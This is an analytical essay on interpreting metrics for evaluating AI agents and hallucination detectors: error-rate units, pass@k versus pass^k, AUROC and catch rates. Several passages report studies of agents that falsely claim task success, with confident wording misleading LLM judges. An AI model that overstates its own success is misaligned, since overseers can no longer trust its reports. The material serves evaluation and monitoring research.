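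The formula predicts real reports poorly because errors are seldom independent. One misunderstanding can make several claims wrong, and some tasks produce more errors than others. In the detector test by Yang and colleagues, about 20.5% of claims were unfaithful and reports averaged 5.76 claims. If errors were independent, about 73% of reports would contain an unfaithful claim, but the annotators found that 37.24% did.

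The way errors are distributed across the paper's reports explains much of the gap. Of the 435 reports, 273 had no unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. If the reports in the detector test are a subset of these, the full set contains at least 484 unfaithful claims. The reports with one or two account for 148, which leaves at least 336 for the 57 reports with three or more, or almost six each. So 13% of the reports contain more than two thirds of the unfaithful claims. Length is part of the reason, since those 57 reports average more unfaithful claims than a typical report has claims in total.

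Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their 480 replies contained 475 gaps, almost one per reply. If gaps occurred independently and at the same rate in every reply, about 63% of replies would have at least one, but only 46% did.

Unless errors are assumed to be independent, a claim-level error rate only sets limits on the share of reports that contain an error. If every report has ten claims and 5% of all claims are wrong, that share can range from 5%, if every claim in the affected reports is wrong, to 50%, if no report has more than one error. An average error count is even less informative. The replies that Jiang and colleagues checked for accuracy contained an average of 0.73 factual errors, which could mean one error in 73% of replies or ten errors in 7.3%.

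Some papers report enough detail to avoid this problem. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tests systems that retrieve legal texts before answering a question. It gives error rates both per claim and per answer, and also reports how many answers contain each number of unsupported claims. These counts show that one of the stronger systems gave one answer with eight unsupported claims and another with nine, which neither error rate would show.

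Authors sometimes confuse the units. In a small test of three AI tools on questions about documents, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. The paper then states that 64% of the responses with hallucinations introduced inaccuracies or tangents, but no whole number out of 12 gives 64%. The percentage probably counts individual hallucinations, with a total of 36, because 23 of 36 is 64% and 5 of 36 is 14%, which matches the paper's statement that 5 cases were 14%. That would average three hallucinations per affected response, consistent with the paper's remark that hallucinations cluster.

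Some percentages include only errors in the denominator. Yang and colleagues report that 69.3% of unfaithful claims overstate the task's success. This figure comes from 339 claims in a separate collection, in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Multiplying it by the 37.24% would not give the share of reports that overstate success, because 69.3% is a share of claims and 37.24% is a share of reports. The samples also differ, since the 339 claims include only problems that a user noticed.

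### One success or every success

Whether an agent can do a task and whether it does the task every time are separate questions. Cao and colleagues report three figures for GPT-5 in Retail that bear on them:

- Mean success, 0.79, is the share of all runs that succeeded.
- Pass@4, 0.92, is the share of tasks in which at least one of four runs succeeded.
- Pass^4, 0.58, is the share of tasks in which all four runs succeeded.

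The first figure is a percentage of runs, and the other two are percentages of tasks. Because each task had exactly four runs, a fuller breakdown can be calculated from these figures. GPT-5 never solved 8% of the tasks, always solved 58%, and solved the remaining 34% only some of the time. About 62% of the runs in that last group succeeded.

These figures can't be calculated from the mean success rate alone. If every task had the same 79% chance of success and runs were independent, pass@4 would be 1 − 0.21^4, or 0.998, and pass^4 would be 0.79^4, or 0.39. The real figures are closer together because tasks differ in difficulty, so successes are concentrated in the easier ones.

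Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own success probability, ρ. Mean success is the average of ρ over tasks, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − ρ)^k, and pass^k is the average of ρ^k. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 80% of the time on a task that makes up the rest. Its mean success is 0.35. By their definitions, its pass@4 is 0.69 and its pass^4 is 0.10. An agent with a 35% chance on every task has the same mean, but a pass@4 of 0.82 and a pass^4 of under 0.02.

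A higher *k* can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so figures with different values of *k* are not comparable. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested GPT-5 in the agent program Agent S3 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% all ten times. With three runs, its pass^3 was 45%. The 36% is not comparable with GPT-5's 58% in Retail, because it requires ten consecutive successes rather than four and the tasks are different.

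A study can also make more than *k* runs per task. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeed, its estimated pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. For example, three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5.

Pass@k is useful when failed attempts do no harm and something reliable, such as a test suite, can pick out the one that worked. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong flight can't rely on a second attempt, so pass^k is the better measure in that case. Retries help even less when an agent falsely reports success, because a user who believes the report has no reason to ask again.

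Studies also differ in what they count as a pass. When a run must also satisfy the six checks of conduct, GPT-5's pass^4 in Retail falls from 0.58 to 0.24. (Its gated success rate per run is coincidentally also 0.58.) Jiang and colleagues use pass@k for the chance of getting a usable reply. For one open-weight model, it rose from 0.36 with one sample to 0.81 with sixteen, but those samples were sixteen versions of a message based on the same work.

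Repeated runs also add less evidence than their number suggests. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider population, the variance of the mean success rate is, as Milletarì and Kundu derive,

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within tasks) / number of tasks

More runs per task reduce only the variance within tasks. Suppose an agent always solves 25 of 50 tasks and never solves the other 25. Running each task four times gives 200 results, but the standard error of the success rate is still 7.1 percentage points, the same as with one run per task. Treating the results as 200 independent cases would understate the error as 3.5 points.

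### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" for properties that they try to separate from the success rate. They borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 is best.

| Dimension | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
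| | Action types | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs of the same task |
| | Action order | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs |
| | Resources | Stability of cost, time and similar quantities between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected tool failures divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
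| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Closeness of the agent's stated confidence to its actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC of the stated confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity, among tasks with a violation |

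Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency gives full marks to a task the agent never solves, as well as to one it always solves. GPT-5's Retail runs in the study by Cao and colleagues would score roughly 0.7, and the 8% of tasks it never solved would raise the score. An agent that failed every task and always stated zero confidence would get a perfect 1 for both outcome consistency and the Brier score.

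Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on tau-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark of general research and file-handling tasks. They found that overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose considerably. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes the success rate. Predictability is measured only by the Brier score. Newer agents could therefore be failing much less often despite the small improvement in reliability. The finding also doesn't show whether agents falsely report success more or less than before.

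The overall score also leaves out safety, so that an average does not hide rare but severe harm. The two safety measures have different denominators. Suppose one agent commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks and another commits a mild one in 40%. With the paper's severity weights of 1 for high and 0.25 for low, the first agent scores 0 on harm severity and the second scores 0.75. The paper's combined safety score is 1 minus the product of violation frequency and average severity. On that score the order reverses, and the first agent gets 0.99 and the second 0.90.

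The AUROC in this set measures how well the confidence an agent states after finishing separates its successes from its failures. It uses no outside detector and treats successes as the positive class. The printed formula gives no credit for ties, although an AUROC normally counts each one as half. An agent that stated the same confidence after every run would score 0 by the printed formula and 0.5 by the usual definition.

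## The case for AUROC as a common scale

Converting every rate to a single denominator takes counts that many papers don't publish. AUROC seems to avoid this problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. Four of the datasets have equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and in the other two, one class makes up less than a third. Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider AUROC suitable for comparing detectors across all six for the usual reasons: it needs no threshold and does not depend on class balance. If they are right, a reader could compare AUROC values from two papers without knowing anything about prevalence or review capacity.

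### Why prevalence drops out

AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher score, with a tie counted as half. A test set with *m* positives and *n* negatives contains *m* × *n* such pairs. Replacing each negative case with ten copies repeats every pair ten times, so the share stays the same.

The invented detector from the earlier example has three thresholds, which divide its scores into four bands:

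| Score band | Share of false successes | Share of true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40% | 2.5% |
| Second | 30% | 7.5% |
| Third | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest | 10% | 70% |

A false success in the highest band outscores 97.5% of the true successes and ties with the other 2.5%, so on average it wins 98.75% of its comparisons. Doing the same for each band gives

0.40 × 0.9875 + 0.30 × 0.9375 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.87

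Every number in this sum is a share within one class, so the AUROC for the more capable agent in that example is still 0.87, even though the detector's precision falls from 75% to 33%.

A popular alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve, changes with prevalence because it plots precision against catch rate, and precision depends on prevalence. For the invented detector, the area falls from 0.72 to 0.36 between the two agents (weighting the precision at each threshold by the catch rate that the threshold adds). Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, but their precision-recall area equals the prevalence. In an endoscopy benchmark published in June 2026, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which looks for contradictions between repeated answers, scored 77.1 out of 100 on precision-recall area and 50.1 on AUROC. Positive cases made up 76.5% of the test set, so the 77.1 is barely better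 than chance, though it would be an excellent result at a prevalence of 7%.

AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores and depends only on their order. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, simulated two models that made identical predictions on 10,000 cases. One model's confidence matched its accuracy. The other ranked the cases in the same order, but all its confidence values were between 0.9 and 1. Their average calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUROC of 0.82. Researchers can therefore use AUROC to compare a language model's stated confidence with the output of a statistical classifier, although the two numbers mean different things.

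Rescaling is harmless only if scores that differed before still differ afterward. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) stored an image classifier's confidence scores at three levels of numerical precision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. At the lower precisions, many high scores had rounded to exactly 1, which erased their order.

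The independence from prevalence, too, holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution. They do if someone removes true successes from a test set at random, but they may well not if prevalence changes because the agent improved. A better agent may stop making clumsy errors and leave only false successes that closely resemble true ones. The detector's AUROC would then correctly fall, because the two classes would be harder to tell apart.

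### What the detector has to tell apart

AUROC does not depend on the sizes of the two classes, but it does depend on what they contain. Suppose a share *w* of the negative cases is of one kind and the rest are of another. A randomly drawn negative case is of the first kind with probability *w*, and the positive case then outscores it as often as it does in a test against that kind alone. Therefore

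AUROC (all negatives) = w × AUROC (first kind) + (1 − w) × AUROC (second kind)

The formula is exact, and it extends to any number of kinds. It works for a mixed positive class as well.

In Advani, the two kinds of negative give opposite results. Five language models judged about 300 tau2-bench runs, a mixture of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence, and Advani converted the reply into a failure score. Against true successes, the highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the runs without the closing message. Against honest failures, every combination of judge and prompt scored between 0.18 and 0.30.

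The AUROC values below 0.5 in this second comparison don't show that a judge would do worse than a coin toss at finding failed runs, so Advani's description of the judges as anti-correlated with the truth is too harsh. Both classes consist of failed runs, so the correct reply is "not completed" in every case, and a judge that gave this reply with the same confidence each time would have an AUROC of 0.5. Values below 0.5 mean that judges recognise a failure more readily when the agent reports it, as one would expect, and are useful evidence that confident wording misleads judges.

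The mixture formula shows how much the choice of negatives could change a single judge's AUROC. The calculation below uses an AUROC of 0.64 against true successes and assumes 0.25 against honest failures. The 0.25 is illustrative because Advani gives only the range for that comparison.

| Negative class | Share of honest failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True successes only | 0% | 0.64 |
| All other clearly labelled runs on tau2-bench (8,146 true successes, 753 honest failures) | 8% | 0.61 |
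| Equal numbers of both | 50% | 0.45 |
| Honest failures only | 100% | 0.25 |

The judge's scores are the same in every row. Once honest failures exceed about 36% of the negatives, the AUROC drops below 0.5.

The mix of negatives can also change unintentionally. In the earlier invented example, the older agent had 200 honest failures and 600 true successes, while the newer one had 30 and 850. If a study counted both kinds as negatives, the same judge would have an AUROC of 0.54 on the older agent and 0.63 on the newer one. The judge would appear to have improved, even though it separates false successes from each kind of negative only as well as before.

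Advani's comparison of the two benchmarks has this problem, because the negative class is not the same on both:

| System and benchmark | Negative class | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, tau2-bench | True successes | at most 0.64 |
| Judges, tau2-bench | Honest failures | 0.18–0.30 |
| Judges, AppWorld | Honest failures | 0.27–0.54 |
| Trained detector, tau2-bench | True successes | 0.83 |
| Trained detector, AppWorld | Honest failures (inferred) | 0.95 |

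With honest failures as the negative class on both benchmarks, the judges did better on AppWorld than on tau2-bench. A likely reason is that the AppWorld judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, with no closing message in which the agent could admit or deny anything. The paper's abstract suggests the opposite ranking, because it reports that no judge exceeds 0.65 on tau2-bench and that the same judges reach "only 0.54" on AppWorld.

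The AppWorld detector's negative class appears to be honest failures, although Advani's general description of the detectors gives it as true successes. The detector's test cases on AppWorld add up to 1,879, which is exactly the number of false successes and honest failures combined. Advani also lists the call sequences that point to false success and those that point to honest failure, but none for true success.

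If the inference is right, the 0.95 is of little use for monitoring, because the agent's own status field already separates these two classes with an AUROC of 1. The result does show that the agent's actions differ between the two kinds of failure. But an operator needs to separate the 1,425 false successes from the 589 true successes that carry the same status, and the detector's AUROC on that task could be much lower or even higher.

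### Labels that reward the wrong thing

Two studies can use the same definitions of positive and negative and still disagree about which cases are which. If the labels contain errors, the classes are mixtures and the formula above applies again. Let *a* be the share of labelled positives that are truly positive and *b* the share of labelled negatives that are truly negative. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

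measured AUROC − ½ = (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.82. Random errors make a detector look worse than it is, but errors that correlate with the detector's scores can make it look better.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows this happening in research on hallucination detection. The study had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD), and scored the answers with several published detection methods. It then labelled the same answers in two ways. The traditional method, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and any answer scoring below 0.3 counted as a hallucination. In the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct.

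These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

| Detection method | What it measures | Word-overlap labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Diversity of the model's internal states | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Consistency of internal states across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
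| Perplexity | How unlikely the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning between repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks last with word-overlap labels and first with judge labels. With word-overlap labels, answer length beats every proper detection method. Apart from length, perplexity changes the most. The paper reports its drop as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower value. Divided by the starting value, the drop is 31.5%. Perplexity's advantage over the chance level of 0.5 fell by about three quarters.

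Length does so well because ROUGE-L penalises long answers. One of the paper's examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model replied with a correct twelve-word sentence ending in that year. By the usual formula the sentence scores 2/13, or 0.15, which is below the 0.3 cutoff, so it counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, no answer of six words or more can reach 0.3. Mistral answered 39.0% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to the judge but only 7.8% according to ROUGE-L, so at least 31% of its answers were judged correct but labelled hallucinations by ROUGE-L. The internal-state methods also respond to length, so they and the labels were partly measuring the same irrelevant property. For Mistral, the correlation with length was 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank.

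No fixed correction can turn one kind of AUROC into the other, because the difference depends on the model, the questions and the prompt. For Llama on TriviaQA, switching to the judge's labels raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789 and that of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, Llama's average AUROC for perplexity was almost the same under both labels (0.783 and 0.784), while Mistral's still fell from 0.777 to 0.635.

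The paper reports even larger changes in the area under the precision-recall curve, but some of these only reflect changes in prevalence. For Mistral on SQuAD, perplexity's score on this measure fell from 0.951 to 0.754. According to the paper's accuracy figures, 94.2% of those answers were hallucinations by word overlap and 74.7% by the judge, so random scores would have achieved about 0.94 and 0.75. The AUROC was 0.516 with one set of labels and 0.500 with the other, so perplexity performed roughly at chance with both, which the precision-recall figures alone don't show.

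The judge's labels also contain errors. Three people labelled each of 200 answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, and their labels matched the judge's much more often than ROUGE-L's. The study left out answers on which the two methods agreed, so it supports preferring the judge but doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong overall. The AUROC values in the right-hand column are therefore better estimates, but they may still be inaccurate.

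There is a similar concern about Advani's tau2-bench detector. It might simply have learned the labelling rule, because its input includes the same closing messages whose wording decided which failures were false successes. When Advani removed the detector's 30 most important word features, the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training it on everything except the closing message gave 0.924. Both tests used a random split of the runs, which produces higher values than the 0.83 for unfamiliar tasks. The labelling rule therefore explains little of the result.

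### Test sets that give away the answer

Even correct labels don't make AUROC comparable if the detector can guess them from how the test was built. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose AUROC because it should be comparable across datasets, but they found strong evidence that it often isn't. In four of their six datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. To measure how much this reveals about the labels, they built a baseline that compares only the wording of the answers and has no access to the model being tested. On HaluEval, a widely used dataset of this type, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98.

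They also introduced a detector of their own, DRIFT, a classifier trained on how a model's internal states change between layers. These are its results on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, next to the wording baseline:

| Dataset | Model writes its own answer | DRIFT | Wording baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | No | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| MedHallu | No | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Legal | No | 0.53 | 0.89 |
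| HaluBench | Yes | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| RAGTruth | Yes | 0.47 | not applicable |

The AUROC of one detector on one model thus ranges from nearly perfect to slightly below chance. Differences in prevalence cannot explain this range, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A reader who saw only the 0.96 might rank DRIFT far above a detector that scored 0.75 on a harder dataset.

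The high score on HaluBench is better evidence of real ability, but weaker than the paper suggests. In one of the paper's diagrams, the wording baseline scores about 0.50 on datasets where the model writes its own answers, but in the main results it scores 0.77 on HaluBench, so wording reveals a good deal there too. On RAGTruth, where human experts checked answers against source documents, the paper states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. However, its table also includes a score of 0.39 and one of 0.78, the latter for a method that measures how much internal states vary between repeated answers. If the 0.78 is correct, RAGTruth is not the unsolved benchmark that the paper describes.

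A wording baseline takes little work to run and gives readers an idea of how easy the test was, which AUROC alone cannot. *The Illusion of Progress* uses answer length for the same purpose. An AUROC of 0.85 means much more if the simplest available baseline scores 0.55 than if it scores 0.84.

### When every model sets its own test

In many studies the positive cases are the errors of the model under test, so two models have different positive cases even if they answer the same questions. Jaeger and colleagues describe this problem in image classifiers, where methods that improve a model's confidence scores often change its predictions as well. A method can then raise its AUROC by causing additional errors that are easy to detect.

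In a hypothetical example, two models classify the same ten images and rank them in the same order of confidence. Model A misclassifies only the image ranked seventh, while Model B misclassifies those ranked seventh, ninth and tenth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1 | 3 |
| AUROC for detecting errors | 6/9 = 0.67 | 20/21 = 0.95 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.048 | 0.079 |

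B's confidence is far better than A's at revealing errors, as measured by AUROC. But B makes all of A's errors and two more, and a user would not see fewer errors from B than from A at any confidence threshold.

Jaeger and colleagues propose the measure in the last row. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers rather than refers to a person, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The measure averages the risk over all levels of coverage, from only the most confident case to all cases. A system scores better if it makes fewer errors and if it has low confidence in the errors it does make.

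The choice of measure changed which of two methods ranked first. ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate how likely a classifier's prediction is to be right, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a simple method that averages predictions over random variations of the network. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On the risk-coverage measure (multiplied by 1,000), where lower is better, averaging was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, with 5.23 against 5.32, and clearly ahead on CIFAR-100, with 67.0 against 72.7.

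Bernhardt and colleagues had already objected to risk-coverage curves because they mix the model's accuracy with the quality of its confidence scores, which is the very reason Jaeger and colleagues like them. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single model, so it will tend to have the better curve even if both are equally good at detecting their own errors. The extreme case is a model that assigns its confidence at random. Its expected risk equals its overall error rate at every coverage, so if it errs in 4% of cases, its area is about 0.04. That is a better area than either model in the example has, although the random model's confidence is worthless. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore chose AUROC for their comparison of nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images.

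Both groups are right about their own question. Someone choosing between complete systems wants to know how many errors will slip through, and AUROC can point to the wrong system. Someone choosing a detector for a fixed system wants to know how well it ranks that system's errors, and AUROC answers this directly. Jaeger and colleagues limit the confusion by asking researchers to use the same classifier architecture and training when they compare confidence scores. A reader of separate studies can't do that, and the risk-coverage area also brings back the dependence on prevalence that AUROC avoids. (On one point the two studies agree despite their different measures. Neither found a method that consistently beat the simplest one, which uses the classifier's own output probability as its confidence.)

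Rabanser and colleagues' AUROC for an agent's stated confidence has the same problem, because it compares that agent's own successes with its own failures. An agent that fails at many tasks obviously beyond its ability, and reports low confidence on them, will score well. A stronger agent that solves most of those tasks, and whose remaining failures are subtle, may score worse even though its stated confidence reflects its limits just as well.

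### Few positive cases

False successes and hallucinations can be rare, so even a large test set may contain very few positive cases. The hallucination benchmark HalluScan reports an AUROC of 0.932 based on 5 positive cases in a set of 200.

Those 5 positives and 195 negatives form 975 pairs. An AUROC of 0.932 means that about 66 of the pairs are in the wrong order, ignoring ties. One badly ranked positive could account for all of them. If so, ranking it above every negative would raise the AUROC to 1, and ranking it below every negative would lower the AUROC to 0.80.

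Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, derived a widely used approximation for the standard error. For an AUROC of *A* with *m* positives and *n* negatives,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For the HalluScan result this gives a standard error of 0.079 and a 95% interval from about 0.78 to the maximum of 1. The approximation is rough with so few cases, but it shows what matters. Ten times as many negatives would only reduce the standard error to 0.078, while ten times as many positives would reduce it to 0.025. For comparison, DRIFT's 0.915 on HaluBench comes from 250 cases of each class, and its published interval runs from 0.889 to 0.938.

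Advani's results for judges rest on an intermediate amount of data, with about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. By the same formula, the interval around the best judge's 0.64 is roughly 0.56 to 0.72. The whole interval is well below the trained detector's 0.83, but it is too wide to support finer distinctions, such as between that judge's 0.640 without the closing message and its 0.632 with the full task specification. The 0.64 is also the highest of 28 results, so chance has probably raised it a little.

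### Does AUROC weigh errors consistently?

All these limits concern the data behind an AUROC. Hand (2009), in *Measuring Classifier Performance*, criticised the measure itself. A missed failure and a false alarm can differ in severity, and for any given ratio of their severities, some threshold minimises the expected loss. If nobody knows the ratio, it makes sense to average the minimum loss over all plausible ratios, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

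Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to averaging a detector's performance over different assumptions about how much a missed failure matters relative to a false alarm, with weights that depend on how the detector's own scores are distributed. Two detectors with different score distributions are therefore judged as if missed failures mattered more for one than for the other. Hand called the measure incoherent because the relative importance of these mistakes should depend on the application. He proposed an alternative, the H measure, that uses the same weights for every detector.

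Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's mathematics but point out that it assumes an operator who always finds the best threshold for the given costs. If the threshold is instead the score of a case drawn at random from the data, AUROC is again simply related to the expected loss, and the costs are weighted uniformly and in the same way for every detector.

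A short calculation shows what a random threshold of this kind implies. It makes all flag rates from 0% to 100% equally likely. Let π be the prevalence and A the AUROC. The case that sets the threshold is positive with probability π, and a random positive case outscores it half the time; otherwise it is negative, and a random positive case outscores it with probability A. The same reasoning works for a random negative case, so that

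- average catch rate = π × ½ + (1 − π) × A
- average false-alarm rate = π × (1 − A) + (1 − π) × ½
- difference between the two = A − ½

The prevalence cancels in the last line, so at any prevalence, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 has a catch rate that is on average 37 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate.

Treating AUROC as an average over all flag rates answers the objection that it is incoherent, because the average has the same meaning for every detector. But this average gives a flag rate of 90% as much weight as one of 10%, and a team that can review only one run in ten will never use rates above 10%.

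## The case for catch rates at a fixed operating point

A team that monitors agents uses a detector at one threshold, so it needs to know the catch rate at a false-alarm rate or review load it can tolerate. On this view, a high AUROC is only weak evidence that this catch rate is high.

The hint can be badly wrong. Take two invented detectors. Detector A gives its top scores to half of the false successes and 1% of the true successes, and orders all other runs at random. Detector B gives its lowest scores to 49% of the true successes and to no false successes, and orders all other runs at random. Each ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner. If the corner has a false-alarm rate of *f* and a catch rate of *c*, the area under the curve is

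AUROC = (1 + c − f) / 2

The corner is at *f* = 1% and *c* = 50% for A, and at *f* = 51% and *c* = 100% for B. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 0.745.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate of A | Catch rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 34% | 67% | 67% |
| 51% | 75% | 100% |

With 10,000 true successes and 700 false ones, a 1% false-alarm rate means reviewers read 100 true successes unnecessarily, whichever detector they use. At that rate, A catches 350 of the false successes and B catches 14. B is better only at false-alarm rates above 34%, where reviewers would have to read more than a third of the true successes.

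Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make this case for privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by comparing two hypothetical attacks. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data, so it is a detector whose positive class is the training examples. The first attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

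A real attack showed the same problem. The simplest method predicts that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time, but it identified no training examples at a 0.1% false-alarm rate and did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%. Like detector B, it was good only at ruling cases out. It was always right about the 1% of examples with the highest error, but only 48% of the time about the 1% with the lowest.

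Carlini and colleagues object to AUROC because false-alarm rates above 50% are useless to an attacker but contribute more than half of the area. For the invented detector from the earlier sections, false-alarm rates above 50% contribute 55% of its AUROC of 0.87, and those up to 10% contribute 5%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the catch rate at a fixed low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the whole curve on logarithmic axes. *LeakBoost* (2026), a more recent paper on such attacks, describes the focus on low false-alarm rates as the convention in its field and treats the full AUROC as supplementary. It also reports a partial AUROC, which covers only the low end of the curve. For false-alarm rates up to 1%, the partial AUROC amounts to an average catch rate of 25% for detector A and 1% for detector B.

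Measuring a catch rate at a strict threshold requires many negative cases. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 examples from outside the training data, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% meant 25 false alarms. Advani's test of judges on tau2-bench had about 105 true successes as negative cases, so a single false alarm meant a rate of about 1%. Even if a judge had flagged none of them, its real false-alarm rate could have been as high as 2.8% (the upper 95% limit). A test set that small is enough for a rough AUROC but provides almost no information about performance at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

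### Fixing the false-alarm rate or the flag rate

An operating point can be fixed in two ways, which are easy to confuse. One study might compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and another at a flag rate of 10%. With prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, the flag rate *r* is

r = p × c + (1 − p) × f

A fixed false-alarm rate suits a system that acts automatically, for example by blocking flagged runs, because it limits the share of good runs affected. A fixed flag rate suits a team with a set number of hours for review. If the scores within each class keep the same distribution, studies with different prevalence can be compared by their catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, which don't depend on prevalence, while catch rates at a fixed flag rate do.

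The invented detector shows the difference. Of the first invented agent's success claims, 30% were false, compared with 6.7% of the more capable agent's. The calculation splits tied scores at random where necessary.

| | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate at a 10% false-alarm rate | 70% | 70% |
| Resulting flag rate | 28% | 14% |
| Catch rate at a 10% flag rate | 29% | 57% |
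| Resulting false-alarm rate | 1.8% | 6.7% |

At a fixed flag rate, the same detector appears to be twice as good on the second agent. The reason is that reviewers of the first agent's work don't have time for all its false successes. Out of *N* cases, the detector flags *r* × *N*. Even if every one of them is positive, it has caught only *r* × *N* of the *p* × *N* positive cases, so

c ≤ r / p

If 30% of runs are false successes (the prevalence, *p*) and a detector flags 10% of runs (the flag rate, *r*), it can catch at most *r* / *p*, or 33%, of the false successes. (If *r* is greater than *p*, the limit is 100%.) The catch rate equals *r* / *p* multiplied by the precision. The invented detector's 29% is therefore a good result, since 87% of the runs it flags are false successes, but a reader who didn't know the prevalence would probably think it poor.

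### Advani's detector and judge

This ceiling affects one of the main comparisons in Advani's paper. Advani reports that the trained classifier finds 4 to 8 times as many false successes as the best language-model judge at the same flag rate. These are the published figures, with the prevalence that each pair of rates implies (precision × flag rate / catch rate):

| Flag rate | System | Catch rate | Precision | Implied prevalence |
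|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Classifier | 51% | 72% | 7.1% |
| 5% | Judge | 6% | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | Classifier | 72% | 50% | 6.9% |
| 10% | Judge | 13% | 58% | 45% |
| 20% | Classifier | 89% | 31% | 7.0% |
| 20% | Judge | 25% | 55% | 44% |

The two systems can't have been tested on the same mix of runs, because rounding explains the small variation within each system but not the gap between 7% and 45%. The classifier's figures fit the full set of runs, where prevalence is 7.0%. The judge's figures fit the smaller set for testing judges, which has about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because Advani doesn't state which test set each row comes from.

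If the inference is right, the judge could not have matched the classifier's catch rate. At a prevalence of 45% and a flag rate of 10%, the judge would have caught about 22% of the false successes even if every flag had been correct, compared with the classifier's 72%.

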